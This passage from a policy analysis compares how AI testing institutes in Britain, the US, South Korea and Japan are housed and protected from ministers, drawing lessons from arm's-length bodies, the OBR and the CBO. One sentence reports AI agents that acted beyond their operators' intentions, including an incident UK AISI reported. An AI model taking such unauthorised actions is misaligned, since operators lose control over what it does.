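In July 2024 the Government Digital Service moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. The committee later found that the move had caused operational delays, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. The service was much larger than UK AISI and took on other teams at the same time, so a small institute may face less delay.

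There is little sign so far that the move has damaged UK AISI's work. Its stated mission has not changed, ministers promised it more money in October, and it was testing new models that month. Its reported trouble getting American models in September had a cause outside Whitehall. The institute lost its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, at the end of September. The Cabinet Office gave personal circumstances as the reason in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and she stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce. But resignations and missed projects would take longer than a few months to show, and the government has not published figures on staff turnover since the move.

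A subtler risk is a conflict of interest at UK AISI's new host, the Cabinet Office. It now has to persuade the civil service to use more AI, while UK AISI may find that a system the government has bought is easy to manipulate. DSIT, the previous host, had a similar conflict because it also promoted the AI industry, but the move puts the conflict closer to the prime minister.

### South Korea: a research institute with a law behind it

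South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. ETRI is a legal entity with a basis in statute. It is one of several science institutes under a national research council, which appoints their heads. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees the council.

ETRI's money comes partly from a direct government contribution and partly from research projects, most of them for ministries. Since 1996, a funding rule called the project-based system has made its researchers' pay depend partly on the projects they win. The government announced in 2025 that it would phase the system out. A testing team that relies on projects has to keep a ministry interested in each piece of work and may struggle to pay for a test that no ministry has asked for.

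ETRI also develops AI, including language models, and does joint research with Korean companies. This gives the testers experienced colleagues and equipment. It also means they could have to evaluate a model that ETRI or one of its partners helped to build, a problem CAISI does not have at NIST.

The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute a firmer legal footing than CAISI or UK AISI. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its work, including analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. It also lets the government help fund the institute within the limits of the budget.

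Article 12 allows the minister to run an institute and the government to fund it, but requires neither. It does not name ETRI as the host and sets no rules for appointing or dismissing a director. It leaves further details to presidential decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. A hostile minister could therefore deprive the institute of funds without breaking the law, although the article would remain in place for a successor to use, much as the 1972 act remained in place for the Office of Technology Assessment.

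### Japan: one host and many ministries

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which runs the national examinations for IT engineers and advises on cybersecurity. The IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of Japanese public body with its own legal personality and a degree of managerial freedom. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry sets the IPA's objectives for several years at a time and appoints its head.

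The IPA provides the institute's secretariat, but the industry ministry does not steer the institute alone. About ten ministries and agencies took part from the start, including the Cabinet Office, the National Security Secretariat and the ministries responsible for communications, foreign affairs and defence. Public research bodies such as RIKEN also contribute.

No single minister can easily redirect a body with so many sponsors, which gives it some protection that no law provides. But the sponsors have to agree, and ministries with different interests would find it easier to approve a general guide than a critical report on a named company's model. That could explain why the institute's early publications were mostly general guides, including one on what to evaluate and another on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The institute was also small and new, which could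 explain this too.

Japan's AI Safety Institute still rests on a government decision. Parliament passed the country's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. The act created an AI headquarters under the prime minister and gave the government general duties to promote and investigate AI, but it does not name the institute. The law that establishes the institute's host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, protects only the host.

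### The four arrangements compared

| | CAISI | UK AISI | South Korea's institute | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Cabinet Office; DSIT until July 2026 | ETRI, a state-funded laboratory | IPA, an incorporated administrative agency |
| Legal basis | None of its own | None of its own | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which permits but does not require it | None of its own; the AI Promotion Act does not name it |
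| Who appoints the head | Commerce Department, though the White House removed a director in 2026 | The host department, under ministers | Article 12 sets no rule | No statutory rule; the post sits within the IPA |
| Who can move it | The commerce secretary or the president | The prime minister | The government, by ministerial decision or decree | The government, in practice with the agreement of several ministries |

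In all four countries the executive can move the testing bodies without asking the legislature. Some of the host agencies are better protected. NIST, ETRI and the IPA each have a basis in statute, so a new leader would need to change the law to abolish one of them. DSIT had no such protection, and neither does the Cabinet Office in its present form.

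## Arm's-length bodies in the United Kingdom

NIST, ETRI and the IPA each have some legal separation from the ministers above them. Britain usually creates such separation through an arm's-length body. The government recognises three kinds, and UK AISI is none of them. The guiding principle in the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* is that the choice of kind should depend on how much freedom from ministers a body needs to do its job.

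### The three forms

An executive agency is a clearly defined unit of a department that legally remains part of it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Public bodies reform*. The Met Office, which forecasts the weather, is one. Public Health England was another. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the health secretary announced that he would replace it, and it closed the following year.

A non-departmental public body (NDPB) sits outside any department, under a board whose members the minister appoints. Most NDPBs have their own legal personality, so they can employ people and sign contracts in their own name. Sport England and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, are both NDPBs.

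A non-ministerial department is a full government department without a minister at its head. Parliament votes its money directly rather than through a sponsor, the department that funds and oversees an arm's-length body. The Food Standards Agency took this form in 2000, after the BSE crisis had discredited the agriculture ministry, which both promoted farming and policed food safety. UK AISI's new host has a similar but milder conflict between its roles.

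| | Executive agency | Non-departmental public body | Non-ministerial department | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The parent department | Usually the body itself; most staff are not civil servants | The body itself; staff are civil servants | The host department |
| Who directs the work | A chief executive, within policy set by ministers | A board, within a strategic framework set by the minister | A board or chief officer, under the body's own statute | Its directors, on ministers' instructions |
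| Who accounts to Parliament | The minister | The minister for overall performance, the chief executive for spending | Its own head, though a minister speaks for it in debates | The minister |
| How it can be closed | Ministerial decision | Legislation, if an act created it | Usually an act | Ministerial decision |

These arrangements are typical, but there are many exceptions. For example, the Health and Safety Executive is an NDPB staffed by civil servants, and some NDPBs have no statute, which makes them easier to close. *Tidying of the quangos?* (Foster, 2016) describes a report for the Cabinet Office that found officials were often confused by the categories.

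No form of arm's-length body is fully protected from ministers. In 2010 the coalition government moved responsibility for nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the health department. The agency kept its statutory basis and its independence but lost a policy area in which it had annoyed food companies.

### Framework documents

A framework document is the written agreement between an arm's-length body and its sponsor department. It usually covers who appoints the board, how much the body can spend without approval, and what it has to report. One example is the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which DSIT agreed with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of high-risk research, and the Treasury approved. The agreement ranks below the act that created ARIA, and ARIA must also follow government-wide guidance and other instructions from DSIT, the Cabinet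 Office and the Treasury.

The framework document does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities, so a body whose sponsor ignored it would probably get little help from a court. It is still useful because it puts the expected behaviour in writing. If it promised that a testing body could publish its evaluation methods without ministerial clearance, a minister who blocked publication would be breaking a written commitment and might have to explain why to a select committee. The Cabinet Office could quickly write a similar agreement for UK AISI without an act of Parliament or a change in the institute's status, but a later minister could rewrite it just as quickly.

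### Where UK AISI stands

UK AISI is legally part of a government department and has less formal separation than the Met Office, although its chair, vice-chair and two directors make it look like a separate organisation. Viscount Camrose (2024) said in a written ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute reported directly to the technology secretary, who would update Parliament "in the usual way". The institute would publish its findings where "appropriate", after considering commercial secrets and national security, but he did not say who would decide this.

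In 2025, this reporting line gave Kyle enough authority to tell the institute which models to test. A minister could use the same power to tell it not to test a particular developer's models, without having to inform Parliament.

Civil servants use a chart in the *Executive Agencies Guidance* to classify new bodies. The first question is whether a department should deliver the service internally. If the work needs outside technical expertise and political impartiality, as testing AI models does, the chart leads away from executive agencies and towards the other two forms, which are more independent.

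If UK AISI were an NDPB with its own legal personality, it could sign agreements with developers itself. Had it been one when Burnham dissolved DSIT, those agreements would have stayed with the institute, and only its sponsor would have changed. An executive agency would have moved with its department, as UK AISI did. Becoming an agency would still help somewhat, because the institute would get a chief executive with defined responsibilities and would normally publish its own annual accounts, so a budget cut would be easier to see.

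Becoming an arm's-length body is difficult by design. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies* describes new bodies as a "last resort". A department must first exhaust the alternatives, then get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the chief secretary to the Treasury. Since July 2026, the Cabinet Office has also been the department that would have to give up UK AISI.

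### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

ARIA has the strongest protection that Parliament has given a new British research body in recent years. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 made it a legal entity with its own board. Section 8 allows ministers to dissolve it through secondary legislation, but only after consulting ARIA and not within ten years of the act's passing on 24 February 2022. The government's reason, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give 'high-risk' science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021), was that ambitious research requires patience and the agency needed "long-term security".

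Section 8 lets ministers close ARIA without a new act, but only after ten years. If the act had said nothing about dissolution, ministers would have needed a new act to close ARIA in 2032, just as they would today. The section therefore makes ARIA easier to close after ten years than an ordinary statutory body would be. Parliament could still repeal the whole act before then, so the ten-year bar is mostly a political signal.

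Ministers keep other powers over ARIA throughout:

- They fund it through grants, and the act guarantees no amount. A hostile government could leave the agency in existence with almost nothing to spend, as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment.
- They appoint its chair and other non-executive members.
- They can require information from it.
- They can give it binding directions in the interests of national security.

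So far no government has used ARIA's grants against it. ARIA started with at least £800 million for its first four years, according to Marks & Clerk's *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency ARIA gets the green light*, and the 2025 Spending Review promised roughly £1 billion for the next four. The agency has lasted through five prime ministers, a change of governing party and the abolition of two sponsor departments. This is encouraging, but ministers seldom have a reason to resent an agency that gives out research money. A testing body that reported a dangerous flaw in a model the government had just bought would put its protections under much more strain.

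Two parts of the ARIA model would also work badly for testers. Ministers' power to direct ARIA on national security grounds is a narrow exception for a funder of speculative science, but it would cover nearly all of UK AISI's work, which is mainly on cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Parliament would need to word the power much more tightly, for example by allowing ministers to withhold dangerous details but not to change a conclusion. ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The same exemption for a testing body would reassure developers about their secrets, but journalists would lose one of the few ways to discover an evaluation that officials had shelved.

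### The promised law

In a written statement on 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour took office, Kyle announced legislation on the most powerful AI models that would place UK AISI "on a statutory footing" and give it a permanent remit (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). He said a consultation would follow "shortly".

In November Kyle also promised that the bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, Tech Monitor reported. He said this would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Independence goes further than a statutory footing, because an act can name a body and define its duties while leaving it inside a department, as H.R. 9363 would do with CAISI. Hersey (2024),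 in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, reported that Kyle repeated the arm's-length pledge to MPs in December and said the new law would not impose stricter testing conditions on developers.

By early 2025 the plan was fading. Kyle's letter to the Commons science committee that February, about the institute's new name and priorities, did not mention a statute. In March Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) cited a Guardian report that the bill, originally due by the end of 2024, would not appear before the summer, if at all. Ministers apparently wanted to stay close to the Trump administration's approach. According to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, they then dropped the narrow bill in favour of a comprehensive one that would also cover copyright and would not be ready before a King's Speech expected in May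 2026.

The narrow bill would have required developers of large language models to submit them to UK AISI for evaluation. Losing this requirement was arguably worse than losing the change of status, because independence alone would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

The comprehensive bill has not appeared either. Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, and by the end of July 2026 the department no longer existed and the prime minister he served under had left office. In September 2026 Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under Burnham. That month Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs about AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions, including in an incident that UK AISI had reported, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill. In October, according to WAM's *Britain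 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government was "examining stronger legal protections", which commits it to very little.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The committee wants a new statutory regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could pause dangerous training and block releases. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence.

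Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would help it, like NIST, to keep developers' trust. But the committee's list of ten weaknesses in British safeguards includes the lack of legal powers to access models but not the institute's legal status. If Parliament followed the list closely, Britain could end up with an independent regulator relying on evidence from a unit that ministers can still redirect by letter.

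Burnham has treated the institute well so far. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He had also asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The two directors signed the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Its candid warning suited his argument for international guardrails, so the letter doesn't show what would happen to a warning that he found unwelcome. The page carrying the letter still described the institute as part of DSIT, four months after DSIT was abolished.

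### When ministers turn against the form

Arm's-length bodies are also vulnerable to changes in political fashion. In 2010 the coalition government promised a "bonfire of the quangos" ("quango" is a common, mostly unflattering name for such bodies). According to Foster, over that parliament the government scrapped more than 190 bodies and merged over 160 others into fewer than 70. The Public Bodies Act 2011 made this easier by letting ministers abolish or merge listed bodies by order, without a separate act for each. After that, a listed body's own statute gave it limited protection.

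Labour had a similar change of mood just after Kyle's promises. On 13 March 2025 Keir Starmer announced that he would abolish NHS England, the NDPB that ran the health service day to day, and return its work to the health department. A 2012 act had set it up, partly to keep politicians out of routine decisions. Starmer argued that this gave too much power to people voters could not remove.

Abolishing NHS England in law required another act, and ministers expected the whole process to take about two years. Without waiting for the act, they began combining its leadership with the department's and planning to cut the two organisations' combined staff by about half. The existing statute kept NHS England legally in existence and forced a debate in Parliament, but few experts would stay for two years at a testing body that was due to be abolished.

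The following month Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, ordered a review of the more than 300 remaining arm's-length bodies. Departments had to justify each one or see it closed, merged or absorbed. The review made the plan for UK AISI harder to defend, because Kyle's department would have been asking for a new arm's-length body while every department was looking for existing ones to close. There is no public evidence that the review ended the plan, and the reported reasons for the bill's delay are different.

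Starmer's case against NHS England applies only weakly to a testing body. NHS England controlled most of the health budget, and voters blame ministers when they cannot get an operation. UK AISI spends far less, runs no public service and leaves decisions about releases to others, so ministers would give up little democratic control by letting it report independently. Burnham's government also still uses arm's-length bodies. The reorganisation that moved UK AISI into the Cabinet Office created a OneGov Delivery Agency to run civil service recruitment, pensions, security vetting and the Government Car Service "at arm's length", according to the Cabinet Office.

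## The Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official forecasts of the British economy and of government borrowing. The coalition government created it in its first week in 2010, despite having promised to cut the number of public bodies. Like UK AISI, the OBR is a small expert body whose findings can embarrass the government that funds it, but unlike UK AISI, it is protected by an act of Parliament. Events since 2022 have strained several of the act's protections.

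### Chancellors as their own forecasters

Before 2010 Treasury officials prepared the forecasts and the chancellor had the final say. Chancellors also set rules limiting their own borrowing, and the forecasts showed whether they were on course to meet them. Higher forecast growth means higher expected tax receipts, so an optimistic chancellor could promise tax cuts without appearing to break a rule. In 2005 Gordon Brown's Treasury decided that the economic cycle had begun two years earlier than it had thought. Brown's main rule applied over a whole cycle, and the new date added two years of surpluses to the calculation.

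The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, checked some of the assumptions behind the forecasts, but only those the Treasury sent it.

In May 2010 the new chancellor, George Osborne, set up an interim OBR without legislation, much as later governments set up UK AISI and CAISI. Alan Budd, a former chief economic adviser to the Treasury, ran it from the Treasury building with Treasury staff. The old law still applied to its first Budget forecasts, so the National Audit Office reviewed those too, in *Examination of the forecasts prepared by the interim Office for Budget Responsibility* (2010).

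The location soon caused trouble. At the end of June the interim office brought forward the release of its employment forecasts, and hours later David Cameron used them at Prime Minister's Questions to answer a damaging leak about job losses. Whatever the reason for the timing, the early release made the office look like part of the government's press operation. The OBR's own act came into force the following April, after less than a year of interim status, while UK AISI has gone three years without an act of its own.

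### The act, the charter and the memorandum

According to the OBR, four documents set out its rights and responsibilities, and some are much easier to change than others. Parliament must pass a new act to change the existing one. The Treasury writes the Charter for Budget Responsibility, but a new version takes effect only when the Commons approves it. Changing the framework document, or the memorandum of understanding with the Treasury and the tax and benefits departments, requires no vote.

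The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the OBR to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. It has "complete discretion" in how it does this, provided it is objective, transparent and impartial. The Treasury can put guidance in the charter, for example about when a forecast is due, but the act rules out guidance on methods. A chancellor who finds the growth forecast too gloomy can therefore argue with the OBR but cannot order it to use a different model. The Treasury must publish a draft of any new guidance at least 28 days before sending it to Parliament.

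In return, the OBR accepts a narrow remit. It must take the government's policies as given and may not consider what other policies would do, which keeps it from passing judgement on opposition manifestos.

The act also gives the OBR a right of access to government information that it reasonably needs, and lets it require officials to explain that information. Forecasts of tax and benefits depend on records that only departments hold, so a minister who could withhold figures could influence the forecasts. The OBR's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2011) set out how the OBR and the departments would put this right into practice. It also stated that the OBR must be independent "and perceived as such".

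The three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee are responsible for the forecasts. Under schedule 1 to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the chancellor appoints them for five years, and nobody can serve more than two terms. Parliament allowed two of them shorter first terms so that the three posts would not all fall vacant together. Each appointment needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs.

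The chancellor also needs the committee's consent to dismiss any of the three, and must have a reason from a list that includes misconduct, bankruptcy, long absence and breaking the terms of appointment. Since the chancellor can set some of those terms, the committee's veto is probably a stronger protection than the list. At least two part-time non-executive members oversee the OBR's performance. The OBR nominates them, but the chancellor can dismiss them on the same grounds without the committee's consent.

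The OBR must publish every report it makes under its main duty, and the act gives ministers no power to hold one back. It must produce at least two forecasts a year. Each year it must also analyse long-term sustainability and assess how accurate its earlier forecasts were. An outside expert must review its work at least once every five years. A testing body with similar duties would have to tell Parliament regularly which dangers it had missed.

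### Money and staff

The act protects the OBR's budget much less than it protects its members. The Treasury may pay whatever it "considers appropriate", so a hostile chancellor could severely underfund the office without breaking the law. HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) adds a promise that the OBR's funding will always be set at least three years ahead, and the OBR sets its own priorities within that budget.

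The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives its budget as £6.372 million a year for the three years to March 2028. The OBR spent £5.99 million in the first year and had 55 staff at the end of it. The budget does not rise with inflation, so it shrinks a little each year in real terms. When the report came out in June 2026, the settlement had less than two years left, and the Treasury would have to extend it to keep the charter's promise.

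The OBR spends most of this money on staff and office space. UK AISI, which also pays for computing power, costs very roughly ten times as much. The OBR buys its payroll, recruitment and accounting services from the Treasury and uses a Treasury computer network, though it keeps its files separate. A small testing body could share services with its host in the same way and still be legally independent.

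### The forecast nobody asked for

On 23 September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had given him a draft forecast on his first day as chancellor and offered to update it in time. He did not take up the offer, and no law obliged him to, because the act required two forecasts a year but let him choose the dates.

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, government borrowing costs jumped and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement. Forced selling by pension funds made the bond market's fall much worse, so nobody can say exactly how much harm the missing forecast did. The Institute for Government argued that proceeding without one had undermined the credibility of Britain's economic institutions.

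The OBR kept its funding, staff and legal rights throughout, but the chancellor could still avoid an unwelcome forecast by not asking for one.

Parliament closed this gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which took effect that October. Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the Commons, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a report that takes account of it, according to Full Fact's *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out*. If a significant measure has not been through a forecast, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and prepare a report on its own initiative.

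The charter sets the threshold at 1% of national income in any year of the forecast, currently about £30 billion. The OBR totals costs and savings separately, so a package with £35 billion of tax cuts and £35 billion of spending cuts would exceed the threshold even though it added nothing to borrowing. A package with £20 billion of each would fall below it, because the two totals are not combined. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have easily exceeded the threshold. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, but the OBR can still produce a report if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency.

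Parliament can also take duties away. In late 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, decided that the OBR should assess her performance against the borrowing rules once a year instead of twice. The UK Parliament's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) attributes the decision to a recommendation from the International Monetary Fund and the government's wish to hold only one major Budget event a year. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee pointed out to her in *Changes to OBR legislation* (2026) that the law still required two assessments. The government then changed the law in that year's Finance Act. Because of the old wording, ministers had to make the change in public, but a government with a majority needed only a short amendment.

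### November 2025

Before the Budget of 26 November 2025, newspapers carried partial accounts of the OBR's forecast. Briefings on 14 November suggested the public finances were in better shape than expected. David Miles, a member of the OBR's committee, later told MPs that the good news "didn't exist" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The chair, Richard Hughes, had complained privately to the Treasury before the Budget, but the OBR did not publicly correct the stories until two days after the Budget. It then published details of how the forecast had changed from round to round, with the approval of the Treasury's most senior official.

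A testing body would face the same difficulty if a minister misdescribed an unpublished evaluation. The OBR's duty to publish did not help until its report came out, nearly two weeks after the misleading version began circulating. A right to correct the record immediately would be more useful, though the OBR normally wants to keep unfinished forecasts private and does not intend to repeat the disclosure.

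On Budget day, outsiders were able to open the forecast on the OBR's website a couple of hours before Reeves finished her speech, because the OBR had configured the site wrongly. Its non-executive members investigated with the help of Ciaran Martin, a cybersecurity expert, and reported on 1 December that it was the worst failure in the office's history. Hughes took responsibility and resigned the same day, soon after starting his second term. A longer inquiry by the National Cyber Security Centre found many more cases of early access than the first inquiry had, but no sign that anyone at the OBR had released the document deliberately.

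The OBR's founders thought a separate website was important for both showing and securing its independence. Since the failure, the OBR has agreed to publish its market-sensitive reports on GOV.UK, the government's common website, and the Treasury released the March 2026 forecast on its behalf. The OBR still has a legal duty to publish, so it would be obvious if the Treasury refused to release a report, but the government has gained some control over how the reports are released. A testing body might need a similar arrangement, since a leaked report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could do more damage than an early Budget forecast.

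### Seven months without a chair

Hughes resigned, so the Treasury Committee's veto over dismissals did not apply. Its veto over appointments could not speed up the search for a successor. The Treasury did not start recruiting until 20 February 2026, and Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, a former Bank of England rate-setter, in June. Keir Starmer announced that same week that he would step down, according to LBC's *Jonathan Haskel chosen to be next head of UK fiscal watchdog*.

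The committee consented in July. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), it complained that the Treasury had taken more than six months to propose anyone and warned that a future committee could ignore Treasury requests to act quickly.

The OBR kept working because it had two other senior members, Miles and Tom Josephs, who led it jointly and delivered the March forecast on time. Under the act, a vacancy does not invalidate anything the office does. CAISI has a single director, so a vacancy there leaves its host's managers in charge. A committee of three would protect against that, and H.R. 9363 could add one with a few lines of text.

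Haskel's first Budget forecast came out on 28 October. By then Andy Burnham was prime minister and John Healey was chancellor. The OBR cut its growth forecast for 2027 from 1.6% to 1%, and Healey's margin for meeting his borrowing rule in 2029–30 fell from £26 billion to £15 billion, according to LBC's *UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year*. The new chair evidently did not soften the forecast for the new chancellor, but this was a fairly easy test of the OBR's independence because the war with Iran had already pushed up inflation and few people expected good news.

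### What a testing body could copy

The chancellor cannot direct the OBR's methods, but in 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, could direct UK AISI's testing by letter. Under rules like the OBR's, he would have had to set out general priorities in a public document, wait at least 28 days and win a Commons vote, and the institute would have chosen the tests. AI models come out too quickly for a 28-day wait every time, so an act might allow urgent requests, provided the minister reported them to a committee of MPs.

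Parliamentary consent to appointments would be easy to apply to AI testing bodies. Osborne gave the Treasury Committee its veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". The committee has since said that the same argument might apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. UK AISI's leadership would be an obvious place to apply it. An act would have to name the committee that held the veto, because the institute's move to the Cabinet Office means more than one committee could claim it.

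An AI testing body could adopt two of the OBR's practices without legislation. The OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers, their advisers and their private offices. In its annual report, its leaders state whether anyone in government has pressed them to change their analysis, and in 2026 they again reported no pressure. Such a statement is only as reliable as the people who sign it, but leaving it out one year would prompt questions. CAISI could publish a similar log of its conversations with the White House.

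The duty to publish would need exceptions for trade secrets and for details that could help an attacker. The 2024 act is easier to adapt. A similar law could require a testing body to tell a parliamentary committee whenever a developer released a powerful model without offering it for testing. The law would need to define "powerful" clearly, as the charter does "fiscally significant", but the testing body would not need the power to block the release.

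ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed making UK AISI a statutory regulator that could enforce safety standards. The OBR has no comparable power. It can declare that a chancellor is on course to break a borrowing rule, but Parliament, voters and investors decide how to respond.

### Who uses the findings

The government has adopted the OBR's forecasts as the official ones for the Budget, and if it disagrees with them, the charter requires it to tell Parliament why. According to the Treasury Committee, the only other national forecasting watchdogs that produce their government's official fiscal forecasts are those of Belgium and the Netherlands.

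No developer or minister has to act on an AI test result, so UK AISI could have all the OBR's legal protections and still have little effect. The charter offers one partial remedy. It requires the Treasury to respond within a year to the OBR's annual report on long-term sustainability. Ministers could accept a similar duty to answer serious test findings, though the deadline would have to be weeks, because developers can release and replace several generations of models in a year.

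The OBR's influence makes it a target for political blame. Recent chancellors have left themselves so little room under the borrowing rules that small changes in the forecast can force tax rises, and some politicians have blamed the forecaster. The committee told them to stop in September 2026, according to Investment Week's *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat* (2026). If a law made a model's release depend on UK AISI's results, the institute would come under similar pressure from developers as well as ministers.

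### Who holds the evidence

The government already holds the information the OBR needs, so Parliament was able to guarantee access to it with a single section of an act. That section covers only information held by ministers and departments. The same wording applied to UK AISI would give it access to the records of AI systems that departments had bought and perhaps some intelligence on threats, subject to secrecy laws. It would not give UK AISI access to unreleased models, because companies hold those, and the most important ones are in the United States.

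The OBR can also be more candid than UK AISI, because the tax authority cannot lawfully withhold figures from it when ministers dislike a forecast, whereas a developer can withhold its next model after a critical report. Copying the OBR's design without the compulsory testing in Kyle's abandoned bill would protect UK AISI from ministers but leave it dependent on the companies it tests.

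## The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress and projects federal spending, revenue and borrowing. It costs about as much to run as UK AISI and, like the OBR, often produces numbers that those in power dislike. The law protects it much less than it protects the OBR, yet it has worked under nine presidents and contradicted most of them.

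### Congress against Nixon

The US constitution gives Congress the power to tax and spend, but by the early 1970s presidents dominated the budget. The president sent Congress a complete budget each year, while Congress dealt with spending bill by bill and had no way of considering the total. President Nixon also routinely signed spending bills and then refused to spend the money on programmes he opposed, a practice called impoundment.

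Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which restricted impoundment, gave each chamber a Budget Committee and created CBO. Nixon signed it on 12 July, a month before he resigned over Watergate. Joyce (2024) points out in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* that Nixon was then at his weakest politically.

Until then, almost all credible budget figures had come from the executive branch, which had reason to be optimistic about the president's plans. Members of Congress could doubt the figures but had no others to use. The UK government gave a similar reason in 2023 for testing AI models itself.

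### What a cost estimate is

CBO must estimate the cost of every bill that a committee sends to the full House or Senate, apart from appropriation bills. The estimate compares the federal budget over the next ten fiscal years with and without the bill. The projection without the bill, called the baseline, assumes that current laws stay as they are. If a programme would cost $100 billion over the decade under current law and $130 billion under the bill, the cost estimate is $30 billion. For most tax bills, CBO must use revenue figures from another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation.

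A CBO estimate covers costs to the federal government and mostly leaves out benefits, which can make a good policy look bad. A health programme that saved lives could appear more expensive because people who live longer use government-funded health care for longer.

CBO usually publishes the midpoint of a range, so its figure is almost certain to be wrong by some amount. Joyce (2021), in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, still defended the single figure. He argued that Congress needs one number to enforce its budget rules, and that if CBO gave a range, a bill's supporters would quote the low end and its opponents the high end.

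CBO produced 975 formal estimates in 2025, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027* (Swagel, 2026). It also answered thousands of informal requests, which may matter more. Committee staff show CBO a draft, learn that it costs more than they expected, and change it before the public sees an estimate. President Obama promised not to sign a health reform that added to the deficit, so CBO's figures shaped much of the Affordable Care Act.

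### How little the law protects

CBO belongs to the legislative branch, so the president cannot choose its director, move it to another department or hold back its reports. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, a senior member of the majority party, appoint the director after hearing from the Budget Committees. The U.S. Code requires them to choose "without regard to political affiliation" and requires the director to hire staff the same way.

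Nobody enforces the instruction to the congressional leaders. *Congressional Budget Office*, a Congressional Research Service report on the director's appointment, describes an informal practice in which the two Budget Committees take turns recommending a candidate. Press reports suggest that the recommendation has always been accepted, but the leaders could stop accepting it at any time.

The director serves a four-year term that ends on 3 January of the year before a presidential election. That is just after the midterm elections, so the leaders of a newly elected Congress choose the next director. Phillip Swagel has been director since June 2019, and his current term ends on 3 January 2027, the day the new Democratic majorities take office. The law lets him stay until the leaders appoint a successor, and they could also reappoint him.

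Either the House or the Senate can remove the director on its own by passing a resolution, without giving a reason or getting the president's signature. Neither has used this power so far. The OBR's senior members are much harder to remove.

Congress funds CBO through annual appropriations. CBO's authorization allows "such sums as may be necessary" each year and has no end date, whereas H.R. 9363 would build an expiry into CAISI's statute. But Congress could still appropriate almost nothing for CBO, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

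The law ranks CBO's clients, starting with the Budget Committees, followed by the committees that handle appropriations and taxes, and then the other committees. Individual members can ask for information that CBO already has. The law does not explicitly require CBO to serve both parties, but both parties sit on all these committees. Rivlin (2018), in *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office*, explained that either a committee's chair or its ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee, can request an analysis. The minority can therefore ask for numbers that the majority would rather not see.

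The law protects CBO's access to information more firmly. Federal departments must give CBO the available data that the director considers necessary. In 2024 Congress added that no later law can limit this access unless it does so explicitly.

Even so, CBO has lost data it needs. In summer 2024 the Education Department began to receive some student borrowers' incomes directly from the tax authority. This made the figures confidential tax information, which an older law prevents CBO from seeing. Swagel told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that the change would greatly weaken CBO's analysis of student aid. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to harm CBO, and Congress could fix the problem with a short amendment, but CBO has been asking for one since its previous budget request.

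### The Government Accountability Office

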